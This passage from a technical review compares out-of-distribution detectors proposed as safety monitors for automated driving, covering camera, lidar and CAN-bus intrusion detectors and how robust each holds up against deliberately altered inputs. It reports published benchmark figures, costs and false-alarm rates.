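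Järve and colleagues prove that ranking data by density gives the best possible AUROC if unfamiliar data are spread uniformly over the space. But whether data are uniform depends on the scale. Suppose the logarithm of a frame's brightness follows a standard normal distribution. A frame with a log brightness of 0 has a density of 0.40, and a darker frame at −1 has a density of 0.24, so the darker frame looks more unusual. If the monitor uses brightness itself, the densities are 0.40 and 0.66, and the brighter frame looks more unusual.

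The choice of feature space is part of the detector. Järve and colleagues suspect that density estimates often fail on images because pixels are the wrong space, and they present their results as a sign that features work better. They stress that they aim to show the approach is competitive, not superior.

Their experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The AUROC was 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and 0.731 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. These results do not show how the method would perform on a road. Following the path also takes many passes through the diffusion model for each image. A version that needs less computation uses only the error in predicting the noise at the noisiest level, and Järve and colleagues found it more stable.

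### Why the scores cannot be ranked together

The CIFAR example uses the same two datasets and the same method, yet swapping the datasets' roles changes the AUROC by 0.14. Driving studies differ from each other much more. Nitsch and colleagues used ImageNet pictures as outliers, many of them unrelated to roads, while the hardest images for Grounding DINO were familiar streets in thin fog. An AUROC of 0.90 could be poor on the ImageNet pictures and excellent on the foggy streets.

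The mix of outliers can also determine which detector performs best. On fog and rain, GradNorm's average AUROC is 0.985, compared with 0.905 for CLIP's ResNet-50 with a flow. On the two sets with objects, GradNorm averages 0.625 and CLIP 0.87. A researcher who tested only weather would recommend GradNorm, although it did slightly worse than chance on artificial objects.

The studies measure different things. SelfOracle's 0.924 measures how well it separates three-second windows before a crash from other windows. Grounding DINO's 0.95 is for single images with obstacles, whether or not any network made a mistake on them, and Kong and Ramanan's 0.549 for a GAN is for individual pixels. The difference between 0.549 and 0.95 therefore does not measure the gap between GANs and pretrained models. Measuring that gap would require testing both on the same images, with the same familiar data and the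 same false alarm rate.

### Cost, training and outlier data

The practical requirements are easier to compare than the scores.

| Detector | What developers train | Use of unfamiliar data | Work in the car for each frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN discriminator | A generator and a discriminator against each other | Often needed to choose which version to keep | One pass through the discriminator |
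| Autoencoder | One network that copies its input | None with a percentile threshold | One pass through the autoencoder |
| Ensemble | Several copies of the AI module | None with a percentile threshold | One pass through each copy |
| Pretrained encoder with flow | Only the flow | A few images for the threshold in the tests by Keser and colleagues | One pass through a large encoder and the flow |
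| Diffusion model on features | The diffusion model | None with a percentile threshold | One encoder pass and many diffusion passes |

A small discriminator needs less computing time. On an NVIDIA A40, a graphics card for data centres, the larger Grounding DINO encoder processed about 16 full-resolution images a second, so it could check only about every second frame from a 30 Hz camera. A car's computer also has to run the AI module. The smallest CLIP encoder processed 64 images a second but was clearly worse at detecting obstacles. Keser and colleagues suggest skipping frames or shrinking them, although a distant deer could disappear from a smaller image.

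A detector with a pretrained encoder is easier to train than a GAN, because developers do not have to balance two networks against each other and a flow has a single objective that shows whether the fit is improving. A carmaker starting now would have little reason to begin with a GAN on pixels to check only the input. The encoders in the test date from 2021 to 2023, so newer ones may widen the gap.

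Developers could also train the discriminator on Grounding DINO features. This might improve detection further, since Kong and Ramanan's GAN did better on features than on pixels, but the car would have to run the large encoder, and the discriminator would lose most of its speed advantage.

Pretrained vision models cannot replace Volkswagen's two output discriminators, because they encode images and the discriminators score lists of objects. Keser and colleagues offer no ready-made encoder for such lists. An ensemble could check the output, but running several object detectors would take far more computation than running two small discriminators.

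A specialised monitor may be enough to detect known image faults. The German project report *Erforschung und Entwicklung eines hochperformanten Controllers mit Fokus auf KI-basierte Safety-Anwendungen* describes a model that rates image quality in real time and detects fog, dirt and glare. The project studied the model for use in machinery, and the report's summary gives no detection rates.

### Lidar

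Volkswagen's parking assistant also uses lidar, which measures shape and distance and works in the dark. In their review of 3D applications, Li and colleagues call lidar promising for OOD detection but find relatively little research on this use and no dedicated benchmark. A lidar scan is a list of points in space. Distant objects may return only a few points, and nearer objects hide parts of those behind them, so an incomplete scan of an ordinary car could look unfamiliar.

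Without a benchmark, researchers have to make their own outliers. According to the review, Huang and colleagues (2022) inserted objects from other recordings and from a simulator into KITTI scans, then tested five detectors, including softmax confidence, Mahalanobis distance and a normalizing flow. Kösel and colleagues (2024) objected that inserted objects lack natural occlusion and can reflect the laser more or less strongly than real ones. A detector could learn to recognise signs of insertion instead of the object. They proposed testing on real objects from nuScenes, and trained their own detector on enlarged or shrunken familiar objects.

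Detection can also depend on knowing where an object is. Another method in the review was tested on nuScenes with the correct bounding boxes, which a car on the road does not have. As with the method of Nitsch and colleagues, an object that the detector never finds gets no score.

Speed seems to be less of a problem here than for large vision models. Seppänen and colleagues (2024) remove the ground from the scan, group the remaining points into possible objects and classify each group with a small network. They discard groups with energy scores that mark them as unfamiliar, calculate boxes for the rest and then filter the boxes again. The system processed 76 scans a second on an NVIDIA GTX 1060, an old consumer graphics card. It removes unfamiliar groups from its list of road users, so a driving function would still have to treat them as obstacles.

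Lidar researchers also use GANs, though not in the way Volkswagen does. Li and Dong (2023) train adversarial networks to estimate the features of unknown classes, which helps a segmentation network separate unknown points from known ones. As in OpenGAN, the networks generate features instead of raw sensor signals.

The more recent *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025) combines camera and lidar data in a world model, a network that learns how normal driving scenes look and develop. The model trains on unlabelled recordings and needs no examples of outliers. The test scenarios come from a simulator.

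Bogdoll also looks for failures in the AI module itself by comparing two models that learned the same task in different ways. On real recordings, their disagreements revealed whole categories of failure, most often in situations that seemed normal. An input discriminator would not be expected to flag those situations, however well its GAN was trained.

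## Detecting manipulated images and network messages

Someone who deliberately alters images or network messages may be trying to evade the monitor. A monitor calibrated on unintentional anomalies, such as deer, fog and dead pixels, is not guaranteed to detect these changes.

A detection rate is an average over a collection of outliers. If a monitor misses 1% of them, it flags an accidental outlier 99% of the time, because accidents don't select for distance score. An attacker who can compare many variants needs only one that the monitor misses, and the chance of finding at least one among 500 independent variants is over 99%. Conformal p-values do not solve this problem because they limit only false alarms, and even that limit no longer holds if someone has altered a familiar frame to raise its score.

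Smutny's digit discriminators were meant to find manipulated images before they enter a training set. The detectors below check data during operation.

### Messages on a car's internal network

The control units in a car exchange messages over a controller area network (CAN). A standard message has an 11-bit identifier and a payload of up to 8 bytes. The identifier shows what the message is about, such as engine speed, and sets its priority; lower numbers go first. Every unit receives every message, and nothing in a standard message proves where it came from. Carmakers have not widely adopted cryptographic authentication because of its cost and complexity, according to *CAN Bus Intrusion Detection Based on Auxiliary Classifier GAN and Out-of-distribution Detection* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022). A monitor that listens to the network is a cheaper alternative.

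In *GIDS*, Seo, Song and Kim (2019) built such a monitor around a GAN discriminator. It ignores the payloads and turns the identifiers into an image. An identifier such as 2A0 has three hexadecimal digits, and each digit becomes 16 numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. Each identifier therefore forms a row of 48 numbers, and 64 consecutive messages form an image with 64 rows. Most messages repeat at regular intervals, so normal images contain recurring patterns that extra messages disturb.

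GIDS checks each image with two discriminators in sequence. The first is an ordinary classifier trained on normal traffic and one known attack. If it detects no attack, the second, trained in a GAN on normal traffic alone, flags the image when its output $D(x)$ is below 0.1.

The data came from one car, a Hyundai Sonata. The GAN trained on about 1.2 million normal messages, roughly ten minutes of traffic. The test recordings contained four attacks: a flood of high-priority messages, messages with random identifiers, forged engine speed messages, and forged gear messages. The results below are for the GAN discriminator alone, which had not trained on any of these attacks.

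| Attack | Detection rate | Precision | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 99.6% | 96.8% | 97.9% | 0.999 |
| Random identifiers | 99.5% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 0.999 |
| Forged engine speed | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 0.999 |
| Forged gear | 96.5% | 98.1% | 96.2% | 0.996 |

The classifiers trained on a known attack detected at least 98.7% of that attack but almost none of the others, except that one trained on random identifiers detected 33% of the forged engine-speed messages. In this case, a generator provided more useful false data than known examples did.

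This result is far better than that of Kong and Ramanan's pixel discriminator on street scenes, but the task is easier because network traffic is repetitive and the attacks added many messages to it. Like network traffic, an object list is compact and structured, so the result is mildly encouraging for Volkswagen's output discriminators, although situations on the road vary much more than a car's periodic messages.

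Seo and colleagues warn that false alarms can endanger the driver but do not report a false alarm rate. The detection rate, precision and accuracy together imply a rate of about 4–5% in all four tests, which would mean about 5,000 false alarms an hour at around 30 images a second. The message counts in the paper imply a lower rate of 1.4%, which would still mean more than 1,500 an hour.

On a desktop computer with a graphics card, GIDS took 0.18 seconds to check one second of traffic. Seo and colleagues argue that a neural network is difficult to manipulate because its workings are opaque, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that GIDS cannot easily distinguish an attack from a faulty component. A driving function would therefore need other information to decide which had caused a flag.

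### Sorting known attacks and catching unknown ones

Zhao and colleagues wanted a monitor that names known attacks and also detects new ones. They used an auxiliary classifier GAN, whose discriminator has two outputs. One gives the probability of each known class, and the other estimates whether the data are real or generated. The monitor works in three steps:

1. It turns 48 consecutive identifiers into an image, and the classifier output assigns probabilities to normal traffic and three known attacks.
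2. If the highest probability is at least 0.995, the monitor accepts that class.
3. Otherwise, it checks the real-or-fake output. If this output is "fake", the monitor reports an unknown attack. If it is "real", the monitor keeps the most probable class.

Training used the known attacks as real examples, so a "real" input can still be harmful. The monitor depends on the classifier to identify known attacks.

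The experiment used the recordings from the Sonata, with 10,000 training images for each of the four known classes. Zhao and colleagues left the flooding attack out of training and treated it as unknown. The test set had 5,000 images of each class, including the flood. They compared four designs:

| Design | Unknown attacks detected | Precision for unknown attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, low confidence counts as unknown | 67.1% | 74.6% |
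| Classifier from the GAN, low confidence counts as unknown | 94.2% | 90.6% |
| Discriminator checks everything classified as normal | 86.7% | 99.9% |
| Discriminator checks everything with low confidence | 98.9% | 99.6% |

Low confidence alone mislabels some normal traffic and known attacks as unknown attacks. Adding the discriminator's real-or-fake output removes nearly all these mistakes. The final design labelled only 18 of 20,000 images from known classes as unknown attacks.

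The total false alarm rate is higher because the classifier can also mistake normal traffic for a known attack. The published averages imply that the monitor labelled about 0.6% of normal images as attacks. Each image covers about 24 milliseconds of traffic, so this would cause around 850 false alarms an hour. That rate is clearly better than that of GIDS but still far too high for a monitor that stops the car.

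Zhao and colleagues chose the 0.995 threshold from results that included the "unknown" attack, so the attack was not entirely unknown during development. The choice was not critical, however, because the monitor still detected 95.3% of the flood images at a threshold of 0.94. The researchers report similar results with other attacks left out but give no figures.

The network is small, at about 418 kilobytes. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, it processed an image in 0.54 milliseconds with one processor core and 0.20 with four. Collecting 48 messages takes much longer than checking them, but the monitor can update its image after each new message instead of waiting for 48 more.

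Some competing detectors have even higher reported scores on the same recordings, up to 99.999%. Zhao and colleagues consider many of these comparisons unfair because the competing detectors also use the payloads. The attack messages in the recordings had random payloads, which are easy to distinguish from normal ones, and a real attacker might not use them. However, a monitor that checks only identifiers cannot detect false values in messages whose order looks normal. Zhao and colleagues also describe newer, stealthier attacks as a challenge for existing detectors.

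*An Anomaly Detection System Based on Generative Classifiers for Controller Area Network* (2024) describes a later detector that models the message distribution without a GAN. The paper reports better results than earlier detectors on a public dataset, with less training data.

### Recognising altered images

A small change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier choose the wrong class. An ordinary GAN discriminator often fails to detect such changes because the image still looks realistic. Wang and colleagues therefore used an auxiliary classifier GAN to check whether the image fits the label. If $\hat{c}$ is the class chosen by the monitored classifier, their discriminator score is:

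$$S_d = \ln D(x) + \ln p_D(\hat{c}\,|\,x)$$

The first term is low for unrealistic images, and the second is low when the discriminator's class output assigns a low probability to the classifier's label. Suppose an altered 6 has $D(x) = 0.6$, and the classifier labels it a 7. If the discriminator assigns "7" a probability of 0.02, the score is about −4.4. An ordinary 7 with the same $D(x)$ and a probability of 0.95 scores about −0.6. None of Volkswagen's three discriminators, as described, would compare input and output in this way.

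Wang and colleagues trained the GAN only on unaltered images and tested it on three kinds of alteration. They measured the area under the ROC curve for false alarm rates up to 20%, where a perfect detector scores 0.2 and guessing scores 0.02. The ranges cover the three kinds of alteration.

| Detector | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator with class check | 0.186–0.197 | 0.182–0.190 | 0.150–0.159 |
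| Generator's reconstruction error with class | 0.152–0.161 | 0.018–0.025 | Not tested |
| f-AnoGAN, without class | 0.089–0.100 | 0.056–0.058 | 0.052–0.066 |
| ADA, based on a classifier's features | 0.172–0.182 | 0.159–0.178 | 0.131–0.139 |

Reconstruction error was no better than guessing at detecting altered CIFAR-10 images because the generator could not reproduce even unaltered photographs well. Computing it took 12.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.002 seconds for the discriminator. After detecting an altered image, the discriminator could often identify the correct class, with an accuracy of 83–84% on CIFAR-10 when it excluded the class the classifier had chosen.

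In these tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. Wang and colleagues then ran a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a threshold that falsely flagged 14% of unaltered ones. Hardly any altered image fooled both networks when the attacker didn't know the detector. An attacker who knew it and could change the images without limit could make every image fool both. The detector still made evasion harder, because fooling both networks took larger changes than fooling the classifier alone. But a carmaker cannot rely on keeping the detector secret when it installs the software in every car, and a 14% false alarm rate would flag about 15,000 frames an hour at 30 Hz.

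### When the changes target the OOD detector

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) found that standard OOD detectors are also vulnerable: their performance dropped substantially when each pixel value could change by one brightness level out of 255. It proposed ALOE, which trains the classifier on altered versions of both familiar images and outliers, and reported large gains.

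Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, repeated such tests with changes of up to eight levels, which they say leave an image's content unchanged. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, and the AUROCs are averages over eight sets of unfamiliar images.

| Detector | No changes | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
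|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN on pixels | 0.818 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| OpenGAN on features | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| Mahalanobis distance, vision transformer | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ALOE, softmax confidence | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The pixel discriminator, the detector most similar to Volkswagen's input monitor, had an AUROC of zero. It rated practically every altered unfamiliar image as more familiar than every altered familiar one, which no threshold can correct. The most accurate detector on unaltered images, which measures Mahalanobis distance in the features of a large vision model, failed just as badly when both kinds of image were altered. High accuracy on accidental outliers therefore doesn't indicate that a detector can resist deliberate ones.

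ATD, the detector that Azizmalayeri and colleagues developed, is a version of OpenGAN with robust training. Its discriminator uses the features $f$ of a classifier that had itself trained on altered images:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ln \min_{x^*} D(f(x^*))\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ln(1-\max_{x^*} D(f(x^*)))\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\ln(1-D(G(z)))\big]$$

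Here $x^*$ is any version of an image within the permitted change. The formula uses the lowest score that such a change could give each familiar image and the highest score it could give each real outlier. It leaves the generated features unchanged because the generator already produces them to fool the discriminator.

ATD's AUROC is 0.028 lower than that of OpenGAN on features when images are unaltered, but 0.427 higher when both familiar and unfamiliar images are altered. Most of this protection depends on the robust features, since the AUROC with an ordinary feature network was only 0.029. ATD also performed well on images altered to fool other detectors, with AUROCs of at least 0.865. But with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, altering both kinds of image reduced its AUROC from 0.877 to 0.553, which is little better than chance. Like OpenGAN, ATD needs real outliers for training and for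 selecting the discriminator.

Later studies confirm the weakness. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) found that several standard detectors performed worse than chance under some kinds of manipulation, including on the larger ImageNet photographs.

The most recent figures come from Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. Their method, ROSS, requires no retraining. It adds random noise to 25 copies of an image and scores each copy with an existing detector, whose scores are higher for familiar images. It then combines the median score $S_{\text{med}}$ with the typical deviation from it, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$:

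$$S = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\, S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right)$$

The constant $S_{95}$ is the median score that 95% of familiar images exceed, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. If $S_{95}$ is 0.5, two images with a median of 0.7 and deviations of 0.01 and 0.1 get final scores of 1.7 and 0.8, so the image with the steadier scores is rated more familiar. An image with a median of 0.3 gets a final score of 0.3 whatever its deviation, because its median is below $S_{95}$.

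In a test with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, unfamiliar images were changed by up to eight levels to make them look familiar. ROSS raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.038 to 0.527, and that of fDBD, a detector based on the distance to a classifier's decision boundaries, from 0.179 to 0.588. Even with ROSS, fDBD accepted 82% of the altered unfamiliar images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. For changes of up to two levels, ROSS raised fDBD's AUROC from 0.695 to 0.810.

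The changes in these tests targeted the underlying detector, not ROSS itself, so the figures may overstate how well ROSS protects it. Stoica and colleagues say that stronger attacks may still require robust training. Scoring 25 copies of every frame would also take a lot of computation in a car.

### Should the monitor flag an altered familiar image?

The studies disagree on whether a detector should flag an altered picture of a familiar object, such as a car. Wang and colleagues count a flag as a success, while Azizmalayeri and colleagues count it as a mistake because the object is still familiar. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also criticises detectors that reject such images as unfamiliar, and proposes another form of robust training.

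For a driving function, whether the monitor should flag a changed frame depends on the AI module's output. The monitor should flag the frame if the change makes the module label the car as open road, but if the module still detects the car, a flag only causes a needless reaction. Guérin and colleagues would also judge the monitor by whether the module's output is wrong.

None of these image tests used driving data. They also assume that an attacker can set every pixel value exactly, which someone who can only change something at the roadside cannot do. The drop in performance on the road could therefore be smaller, but a carmaker would have to measure it using alterations designed to fool its own monitor.
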